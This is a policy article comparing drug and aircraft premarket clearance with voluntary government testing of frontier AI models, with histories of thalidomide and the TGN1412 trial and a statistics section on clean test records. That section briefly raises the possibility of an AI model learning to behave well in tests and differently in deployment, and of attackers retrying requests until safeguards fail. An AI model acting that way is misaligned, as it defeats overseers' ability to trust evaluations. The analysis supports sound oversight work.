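# Pre-release access and staged testing: what drug and aviation regulation offer voluntary government testing of frontier AI models

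## How governments control products before they are sold

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on new artificial intelligence (AI) models. He said that models that could create security vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Hassett spoke a month after the developer Anthropic had presented Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had let only a handful of partner companies use it, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI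 security executive order*.

Hassett's idea met resistance that evening, when the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that on AI and cyber security the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes pushback from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. In the judgment of the online law journal Just Security, the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI.

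The comparison predates the remark, however, and people still make it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI in 2023, and a number of licensing proposals followed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observed in *An FDA for AI?* that most of this debate had relied on "vague metaphors". The complaint is fair, because people who invoke the FDA usually mean its final approval decision, but many of the agency's rules concern the years before that decision, when patients are already taking a medicine and nobody yet knows whether it is safe. Aviation has comparable rules for aircraft that fly before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted their design.

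### The five parts of premarket clearance

A premarket clearance rule forbids the general sale or use of a product until a public authority allows it. The FDA "approves" drugs and the FAA "certificates" aircraft designs; "clearance" here covers both. Every such rule must specify who may handle the product before clearance, how exposure to it grows, what evidence the authority requires, who decides, and what happens if the authority misses its deadline.

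Someone has to use a product before it is cleared to find out whether it is safe. Pre-release access is permission to do this, and it may be given to the maker's own testers, government examiners or selected users, such as patients in a drug trial. Exposure then usually grows through staged testing, in which each step reaches more people or systems and depends on the results of the previous step. In drug trials, Phase I tests for basic toxicity, generally in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effect in people who have it.

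The evidence may be test results alone, or test results and records of how the manufacturer designed and built the product. The authority's own staff may handle the whole decision, or the authority may delegate part of the checking to people the manufacturer employs or chooses, under the authority's supervision.

The deadline matters because a default rule determines whether the product goes ahead or stays blocked if the authority does not act in time. If the default is permission, an authority that is short of staff or data has to find grounds for an objection before time runs out. If the default is refusal, delay harms the company and any people the product would have helped.

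### What the FDA and the FAA clear

The FDA must approve new drugs, vaccines and other biological products, and the highest-risk medical devices before they can be sold. Each approval covers particular uses, so a company that wants to market an approved drug for a second disease has to return with new evidence. The company or person responsible, called the sponsor, normally tests a drug on animals first. It then files an investigational new drug application (IND), which lets it give the unapproved drug to people in a trial. The FDA can prevent or stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. After the trials, the sponsor submits the results and manufacturing data, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. Under FDA regulations, a trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the IND unless the FDA imposes a hold, but a new drug stays off the market until the FDA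 approves it, however long that takes.

The FAA approves aircraft in stages. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies that match it, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA examines flight software as part of the aircraft or equipment in which it runs. Before the FAA issues the type certificate, the manufacturer's crews may fly prototypes under an experimental certificate, which does not allow paying passengers. The evidence consists of analysis, ground tests and flight tests. For software, the FAA also looks for development assurance, which is confidence based on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked the code as well as on test results. The FAA issues the certificate but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. A manufacturer never gains approval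 just because the FAA has not responded, and an application for a large airliner lapses after five years unless the manufacturer obtains an extension.

Both systems depend on conditions that the rules do not create. Carpenter and Ezell list several for medicines. The regulator can identify the molecule and the firm behind it, and it observes the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm. It also knows where to look for most of the harm. Toxicologists, for example, have studied drug-induced liver damage long enough to define it, measure it and estimate its probability. Companies also find it hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret, partly because insurers will not pay for one that is not on an official list.

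### Frontier models and voluntary testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Its behaviour comes mainly from training on very large amounts of data rather than from code written line by line, so even the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are costly to develop, can serve harmful as well as useful ends, and pose some risks that arise at the level of whole systems rather than with a single user. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a government body tests some of these models before release, and developers take part voluntarily. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had agreements with five large developers, though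 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that it had no permanent legal standing. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

In Britain, developers have used their freedom to refuse testing. OpenAI and Anthropic reported work with both institutes in October 2025, and Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* called that work "voluntary collaborations". Eleven months later Anthropic declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the institute had never before missed one of the company's models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the refusal raised fears in Britain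 that only the US government would review frontier AI in future. Before the end of September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its new models.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the June order gives the US government no authority to approve or block a launch. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes government clearance for AI, cites wording in the order that weighs against reading it as a vetting or licensing regime, but doubts that the government has kept to that wording in practice.

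### Tests that inform and tests that can block

A test only informs if its result goes to somebody who may act on it but the product can go on sale regardless. A test can block a release if the law forbids the release until an authority has accepted the result. The laboratory work may be identical in both cases. For example, an examiner could run the same test and find that an AI model can write working attack software, but the developer would be free to release the model without an authority's acceptance only if the test was there to inform.

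Public discussion often confuses premarket approval with other mandatory regulation. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, for instance, contrasts the voluntary testing of AI with the car industry, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Those standards are binding, but American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets them, and no official has to approve it before it goes on sale. The crash tests inform buyers and regulators, and the government can force a recall afterwards.

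A government can require a test without having the power to block a product based on the result. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not tie those results to an approval decision. Carpenter and Ezell reserve the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which the regulator both requires the firm to test and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next activity.

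They argue that the combination is special because of the incentives it creates. A regulator normally sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments, and very little from the decision. A drug company also expects to submit more products to the same officials, and since new medicines earn more than old ones, even a profitable company has reason to maintain a good reputation with them. A tester without a veto has much less leverage. It can offer expertise, and perhaps the credibility of an outside check, but the developer can decline if it decides those benefits don't justify the delay.

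The FDA often asks for further studies after it has approved a drug, when the company is already selling it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of these commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review. The figure fits the view that firms test most diligently while approval still depends on the result, but it does not prove it, because some post-approval studies take many years and patients have less reason to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe.

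A test without legal force may still delay a release if the developer takes the finding seriously. Governments can also apply pressure by means other than a clearance decision. According to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to government-approved partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses a US directive that came three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, amid a dispute over a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards. By August, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) was arguing that Washington had shown it could have models withdrawn from service. The government can therefore influence a release even when testing is voluntary.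 But these interventions lack the defining feature of approval regulation, a known rule under which a given test result earns permission. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much weight a test result carries.

### How much a clean test record shows

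Whoever receives the results has to decide what to make of a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a tester runs *n* trials of a product and sees no failure. The true failure rate, *p*, need not be zero, since a rare failure can easily stay out of a short series. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean series would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

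(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1% (the exact equation gives 0.99%). With 3,000 trials and no failures, it is 0.1%. To tighten the bound tenfold, the tester needs ten times as many trials.

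The true rate may be far below the bound, which excludes only rates that would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such series. The bound is useful mainly as a check on optimism, since a product that fails once in a thousand uses will still complete 300 trials without a failure about 74% of the time. If 3,000 people have taken a drug without a serious reaction, the bound still allows about 1,000 serious reactions among the first million patients. For an AI model that has handled 3,000 test requests without a failure, the same bound allows 100,000 failures in 100 million requests.

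This assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Trials are not independent when they share a common cause. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one a hundred times, the 3,000 answers may carry little more information than 30 would, in which case the correct bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

It is harder to make tests resemble real use, because testers can only try situations they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach an AI model to behave well in tests and differently in use, a concern that does not arise with a drug molecule. After the test, a developer or customer can retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and the clean record then applies to an earlier version of the system. The formula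 also treats each use as a random draw, which does not hold for deliberate misuse, where an attacker tries one request after another until the safeguards fail.

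## Thalidomide and clearance by default, 1938 to 1962

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, made with the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no federal law required it to. The U.S. Congress (1938) responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Companies now had to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act's rules for new drugs lasted until 1962, when Congress rewrote them in response to the sedative thalidomide.

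### Sixty days to object

An application under the 1938 Act contained the company's reports of its safety studies, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Unless the government intervened, the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the company could start selling the drug. The responsible cabinet secretary, for whom the FDA acted, could postpone that date in writing to as late as the 180th day, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. The drafters of AI bills in 2026 have had to decide whether companies may likewise release a model if the government does not act by a deadline.

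Under the Act, the secretary could refuse an application if the company had not tested the drug adequately, or if there was too little information to tell whether it was safe. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* therefore overstates the burden when it says that an FDA reviewer had to prove a drug unsafe to deny an application. But the secretary could refuse an application for lack of evidence only until it took effect. To suspend it afterwards, the secretary had to find that the drug was unsafe or that the company had made an untrue statement of a material fact.

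When FDA staff judged an application incomplete, they could gain time by sending the company a list of the gaps, because a new 60-day period began when the company resubmitted. The Act does not mention this restart. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* similarly describes requests for further information as a way of extending the legal limit.

The reviewers still had to send each letter on time. Frances Kelsey, the physician and pharmacologist who reviewed thalidomide, recalled in her FDA-published memoir, *Autobiographical Reflections*, that somebody prodded the reviewer on the fifty-ninth day to make sure a letter had gone out if there was any cause for concern. She understood that an application had once gone through because nobody had answered it.

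### Kelsey's review of thalidomide

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, part of Richardson-Merrell, applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. It had licensed the drug from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, and Europeans had been taking it since about 1957. Kelsey had joined the FDA on 1 August as one of about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of whom worked part-time. Her supervisors gave her thalidomide as her second application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

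Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, and all three found problems. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original chemical studies. Oyama noted that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so it may have seemed harmless only because little of it reached their tissues. Kelsey objected to the clinical evidence. As she remembered it, Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies, and they did not support its glowing claims for the drug. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more gaps. John Swann, an FDA historian, said in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that the review clock restarted several times.

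In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, which had reached Washington late. A doctor, Leslie Florence, reported that patients who had taken thalidomide for some time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that was severe in some cases and possibly permanent. Kelsey asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and learned that its contact man, Joseph Murray, had already seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. Murray travelled to Europe and reported that the effect was not especially serious and might come from poor diet. In April the company argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because people could not kill themselves with it. Kelsey was not persuaded that this outweighed what was still unknown. On 25 May she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known of the nerve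 damage without disclosing it forthrightly. He considered her letter slightly libellous.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. A few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine. FDA paediatricians had also recently become concerned about drugs that newborns could not break down. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to do a longer study but offered to warn on the label that its effects in pregnancy were unknown. Kelsey objected because Merrell had no evidence of safety. She admitted that she had not been thinking of missing limbs.

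Merrell had already missed one Christmas, the best season for selling sedatives, and wanted the drug on sale before the next. Murray and his colleagues kept telephoning. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that in the autumn of 1961 Murray brought a group of the company's clinical investigators to the FDA. Kelsey found such meetings an ordeal because companies chose doctors who would support them. At this meeting, somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and those present stopped criticising the FDA when they realised that there were no data.

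On 30 November 1961 Murray phoned to say that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany after reports of birth defects. Merrell did not formally withdraw its American application until 8 March 1962, eighteen months after filing it. Thalidomide caused severe defects in more than 2,500 babies in Germany, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The cardiologist Helen Taussig, who spent about six weeks investigating there in early 1962, thought the number might be as high as 6,000.

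The FDA kept thalidomide off the market without ever refusing it, by finding specific faults in each submission before the deadline. Kelsey recalled that reviewers considered it unfair to save an objection for the next round. A better application might well have passed in the first 60 days, since Merrell could have supplied neat case reports without learning anything about the drug's effects in pregnancy. Kelsey suspected that the company had prepared its application carelessly because European sales made approval look certain.

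### Two and a half million tablets

The 1938 Act kept thalidomide out of pharmacies but let Merrell give it away as an investigational drug. One sentence in the Act required the secretary to exempt drugs intended solely for "investigational use by experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to study their safety. The Act did not require a company to tell the FDA about a trial, to test the drug on animals first, or to limit the number of doctors and patients involved.

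By the time the public learned of the programme, Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. Some of the doctors were running real studies, but Merrell's salesmen had told others that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much with records. An internal FDA memo from October 1962, quoted in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, an account from a survivors' organisation, concluded that the salesmen's manual revealed a "sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program".

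Kelsey had asked Merrell for a list of its investigators and received 30 or 40 names. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell sent its first warning, in December 1961, to only the 37 doctors named in its application. The FDA assumed that these were all the doctors who had the drug. A phrase in Merrell's withdrawal letter in March suggested there were more, and on 6 April Taussig showed Kelsey photographs and case histories that convinced her of the danger. Five days later the FDA demanded the complete list. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* gave the final count as 1,231 doctors, up from earlier estimates of about 100.

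FDA inspectors then tried to visit every one of them. Many were on holiday, and others denied having given out thalidomide or refused to talk, according to an article preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news pages. The FDA eventually learned of about 17 affected births in the United States. Sources disagree on how many were caused by Merrell's tablets. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all 17 to Merrell's trial patients, but Kelsey attributed ten to tablets distributed in the country and at least seven to tablets the mothers had obtained abroad. Her account is more credible because she worked at the FDA during the search and distinguished between the two groups. She thought the count was incomplete. It left out miscarriages and stillbirths, and some patients never knew what they had taken. An earlier American licensee, Smith Kline & French, had also distributed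 samples in the 1950s.

Even these incomplete figures suggest that a properly recorded trial might have revealed the danger. If the ten births were all among the 207 known pregnancies, about one in twenty ended with a malformed child, and the defect was otherwise very rare. But a doctor who kept no records had no way to connect a baby with a sleeping pill handed out months before. The way the drug was distributed also misled a German researcher, H. Weicker, who asked American hospitals whether they had seen an increase in these deformities. Only a centre in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. Weicker discounted the Cincinnati cases because he had gathered from Grünenthal that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, and so expected to find cases all over the country.

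### What the 1962 amendments changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and trying to pass a reform bill. His staff gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*, which ran a front-page story about Kelsey on 15 July 1962. Congress passed the bill unanimously, and it became law on 10 October.

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default by barring companies from selling a new drug until the secretary had approved it. The secretary had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless they agreed on a longer period. If he missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. He could also immediately suspend approval of a drug that posed an imminent hazard to public health, but he could not delegate this power.

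A company now also had to show that its drug worked. The secretary had to refuse approval if there was no "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Doctors' testimonials would not meet that standard. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, to separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

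The new rules for trials responded most directly to what Merrell had done. The secretary could now require a sponsor to submit the results of animal and other preclinical tests before giving a drug to people. He could also make the sponsor keep records and obtain a signed promise from each investigator to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on to other doctors. Congress left these conditions to the secretary's discretion, and the FDA made them compulsory in 1963, in regulations that created the investigational new drug application. Sponsors had to name their investigators, report at least once a year and tell the FDA immediately of any alarming side effect. A trial could still begin without formal approval, as it can under today's 30-day rule.

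Late in the bill's passage, Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a requirement for patient consent. The FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors had shown that many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug. Congress required investigators to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, but made a broad exception for cases where the investigator considered this "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's interests.

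Loose distribution continued even after companies began notifying the FDA. Kelsey, who became head of the branch that reviewed the new filings, recalled that companies later gave dimethyl sulfoxide, another experimental drug, to large numbers of doctors without adequate control, and that the FDA again learned the investigators' names afterwards. Her staff also compared doctors' records with the data sponsors had submitted, and found serious discrepancies and some falsified results. In 1967 the FDA set up a separate inspection unit to check what doctors had actually done, because the filings showed only what sponsors planned.

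### The dispute over drug delay

Critics of the 1962 law argue that it did patients more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many drugs with new active substances companies would have introduced afterwards without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He found little sign that the new drugs were better than the old ones, and estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases. Longer and more expensive trials delay some useful drugs, and companies abandon others because they no longer expect to recover the cost. This harm is harder to see than an injury caused by a drug, because a patient who dies while a good drug is in trials usually doesn't know that it exists.

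Peltzman mainly criticised the 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective, and thalidomide is a weak argument for that requirement. Kelsey had stopped the drug on safety grounds under the 1938 Act. It was also a fairly effective sedative, so Merrell might have met the new standard.

Other replies are stronger. The number of new drugs had started to fall around 1960, before Congress acted, and also fell abroad. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that companies in both countries were getting fewer new drugs for their research spending. But the fall was considerably steeper in the United States, and they attributed a substantial part of the difference to regulation. Their comparison supports a smaller effect than the one Peltzman estimated.

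Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, questions whether 1962 marks a clean break. His history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that FDA reviewers were already weighing effectiveness in the 1950s, though the law mentioned only safety. Kelsey's review supports him, since one of her first complaints was that Merrell could not back up its claims of benefit. If the FDA had been tightening its standards for years, comparing the periods before and after the statute cannot properly measure the standards' effect. Some of that effect would already have appeared in Peltzman's "before" period, and some of the later decline might have happened without the amendments.

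A count of new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a major advance. The 1962 law applied the effectiveness standard to drugs that had entered the market since 1938, and the FDA spent two decades reviewing them with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. Peltzman had inferred from doctors' buying habits that ineffective drugs were a minor problem before 1962, which is hard to accept given the review's results. But the review does not show that the gain from removing ineffective drugs exceeded the loss from delay, because it does not include the useful drugs that companies never developed.

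## Staged trials of unapproved drugs and the TGN1412 accident

The FDA rewrote its 1963 trial regulations in 1987 and has amended them many times since. The current text, *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, forbids most of what Merrell did with thalidomide. A sponsor may send an unapproved drug only to investigators taking part in the trial. It may not promote the drug as safe or effective or sell it commercially, and it needs the FDA's written permission to charge anything for it. It also may not prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval, which keeps the trial from becoming a permanent way of distributing the drug.

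European countries built similar systems. In 2006 a drug trial passed through the British one and put six healthy men in intensive care.

### Thirty days to object

Before anybody takes the drug, the sponsor must show why it considers the trial reasonably safe. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory and animal studies. Toxicologists give animals increasing doses, look for organ damage and, depending on the drug, test for effects on reproduction and the fetus. The sponsor sends these results to the FDA in the IND, with details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, any earlier human use, and any country that has withdrawn it for safety reasons. The IND also contains the protocol, or detailed plan of the trial, and usually a brochure for investigators on the risks to expect. A protocol for the first trials may be an outline, except on points critical to safety, such as blood tests. Later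 protocols must describe every aspect of the study.

The 30-day rule lets the trial start if the FDA does nothing, as the 1938 Act did for sales, but the agency now has much more power after the deadline. It can order a clinical hold at any time, by telephone if necessary, without finding that the drug is unsafe. It can stop a trial because the IND contains too little information to assess the risk, the investigators are not qualified, or the brochure is misleading.

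During a hold, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply, but if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped.

When the FDA was drafting these rules, one commenter proposed that a hold should take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The agency replied in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* that the procedure had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time to decide. The rule that lets a trial begin after a month depends on reviewers being able to stop it the next day.

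### Three phases

According to eCFR, phase 1 usually enrolls 20 to 80 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. In phase 1, investigators study how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they test whether it works against a particular disease and look for common short-term side effects. Phase 3 provides the evidence for weighing benefit against risk and for writing the instructions to doctors. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 80 people with no serious reactions excludes only rates above about 4%, so phase 1 can easily miss rarer harms.

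The phases can overlap, and once an IND is in effect the sponsor does not have to wait another 30 days before each new study. It can start after submitting the new protocol to the FDA and obtaining approval from an ethics board. The same procedure applies if it wants to raise the dose or enrol many more people. The FDA keeps control mainly through its power to order a hold. From phase 2 onwards, it can also order one if the study's design is clearly unable to meet its objectives, because patients would then take the risk without anybody learning whether the drug works.

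### Ethics boards, monitoring committees and urgent reports

An institutional review board, the American term for a research ethics committee, must explicitly approve each protocol before the study can begin, whereas the FDA can let it begin by not responding. The board must also keep the study under review. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution. They check that the risks are reasonable and that participants will understand what they are agreeing to.

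Neither the FDA nor the ethics board follows the results day by day, and in a blinded trial the investigators do not know which patients are receiving the drug, so a growing difference in deaths between the drug and control groups could go unnoticed. Sponsors of large trials therefore often appoint an independent data monitoring committee, usually several clinicians and a statistician, who examine the unblinded results at intervals and recommend whether to continue. US regulations require such a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

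The committee normally uses stopping rules that the sponsor wrote before the trial began. If it stopped whenever a difference looked convincing, it would often mistake chance for a real effect. When no real difference exists, a single analysis at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding one, but five equally spaced analyses have about a 14% chance of finding one at least once. A common rule therefore requires much stronger evidence early on, such as a difference that chance would produce in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Committees may accept weaker evidence of harm, because continuing by mistake can kill people, which is worse than losing the knowledge the trial would have produced.

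Between these meetings, sponsors must also report dangerous reactions. If a patient suffers an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven calendar days of learning of it. For other serious, unexpected reactions, the sponsor has 15 days after deciding that the case qualifies, and it must also warn every investigator using the drug. A reaction counts as unexpected if it is more severe than the brochure describes. For example, if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

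One case of acute liver injury may be enough for a report, since the condition is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs. Events that are common in the trial's patients even without the drug must be reported only if an analysis finds more of them in the group taking it. The duty to report also covers animal studies, foreign data and published papers. Merrell's Joseph Murray had read about thalidomide's nerve damage and not mentioned it to Kelsey. Under these rules, he would probably have had 15 days to report it.

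### Agreeing on the decisive trial

A phase 3 trial is expensive, and a sponsor that measures the wrong outcome may have to run another. A sponsor can therefore ask to meet the FDA at the end of phase 2. The sponsor sends its phase 3 protocols and a summary of the earlier results at least a month ahead. At the meeting, they discuss whether it is safe to proceed and try to agree on the objectives and design of the remaining studies.

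The FDA records any agreement in minutes. If the sponsor then runs the trial as agreed, the FDA presumes that the trial's design and objectives are good enough to support approval, unless an important scientific development occurs. The results still have to be good. Most other FDA advice during a trial does not bind the sponsor unless it comes with a hold.

Agreement in advance makes it harder for the company to choose a more flattering measure of success after seeing the data, and for officials to ask for a different trial after the company has paid for the first. The meeting is optional, but companies have a strong reason to attend because the same agency will later decide whether to approve the drug.

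### Patients outside the trials

Some patients are too ill to wait for approval and cannot join a trial, perhaps because they live too far away or have the wrong stage of the disease. Expanded access lets their doctors treat them with the unapproved drug. The disease must be serious or immediately life-threatening, there must be no satisfactory alternative treatment, and the possible benefit must justify the risk. The FDA must also find that the treatment will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. Without this condition, patients might avoid a trial in which they could receive a placebo, and nobody would find out whether the drug worked.

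Under expanded access, the more people the sponsor wants to treat, the more evidence it needs. For one patient, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone, with the paperwork due within 15 working days. For a larger group, the FDA looks for at least preliminary evidence that the drug works and enough safety data to justify a trial of about the same size. Widespread use for a serious disease ordinarily requires phase 3 data, and the sponsor must be actively seeking approval. Expanded access resembles the limited AI releases of 2026 more than a phase 1 trial does, because its main purpose is to help the user rather than to learn about the product. But the doctor must still report adverse events, and an ethics board reviews the treatment.

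### Six volunteers at Northwick Park

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for rheumatoid arthritis and a type of leukaemia. British and German regulators had authorised the trial, which the research contractor Parexel ran in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in north London. Six men received the antibody, minutes apart, and two received a placebo.

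T cells, which direct much of the immune response, normally need two signals to become active, one through the receptor that recognises a foreign substance and one through a second receptor called CD28. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. TeGenero hoped it would mainly multiply the regulatory T cells that restrain the immune system. Instead, all six men suffered a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins immune cells use to signal each other, and several of their organs began to fail. Two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. All survived, but *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, notes that some suffered permanent injury.

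The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had authorised the trial in Britain, found that Parexel had followed the protocol and given the correct dose, and that the drug was not contaminated. The agency did not address the suggestion that staff should have dosed one man at a time, according to a *British Medical Journal* news report, *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first man already had symptoms when staff infused the last. The MHRA also found failings in medical records, a doctor's qualifications and medical cover, but none of them explained the reaction.

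### A starting dose from monkeys

TeGenero used a standard method based on the highest dose that does no observable harm to animals. Toxicologists convert that dose into a human equivalent, which allows for the difference in body size, and then divide by a safety factor of at least 10. Sims, in *Calculation minimum anticipated biological effect level MABEL and 1st dose human*, a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), set out the arithmetic for TGN1412:

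Highest harmless dose in monkeys: 50 mg/kg

Human equivalent: about 16 mg/kg

With the minimum safety factor: 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 mg/kg

With the factor actually used: 16 ÷ 160 = 0.1 mg/kg

TeGenero's dose was cautious by the standards of the method. The volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, 1/500 of the dose the monkeys had tolerated weekly for four weeks.

The method usually draws on more than one species. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b* describes how researchers tested anle138b, a possible treatment for Parkinson's disease, in rats and monkeys and based the human dose on the rats, which were more sensitive. TeGenero could not compare species this way because TGN1412 bound poorly to the CD28 of rodents. It tested related antibodies in rodents and relied on monkeys for the dose because it believed the relevant part of their CD28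 was identical to the human version.

Researchers later disagreed about why the antibody had not harmed the monkeys. Attarwala cites a finding that the part of CD28 that the antibody binds to differs by up to 4% between monkeys and people. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for scaling doses between species, instead points to which cells carry CD28. Human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to a familiar threat, carry the receptor, but the monkeys' largely do not. This explanation is more convincing because the antibody bound well to the monkeys' receptor, so a small difference in the receptor's structure cannot easily explain why they had no cytokine storm. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers had underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, which attaches to other immune cells.

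On any of these accounts, the 50 mg/kg figure had little to do with human safety. It was the highest dose TeGenero tried in an animal that could not have the dangerous reaction, and a higher dose might have looked equally safe. Dividing it by 10 or 160 could not correct the error, because the monkey data did not show how large the factor should be.

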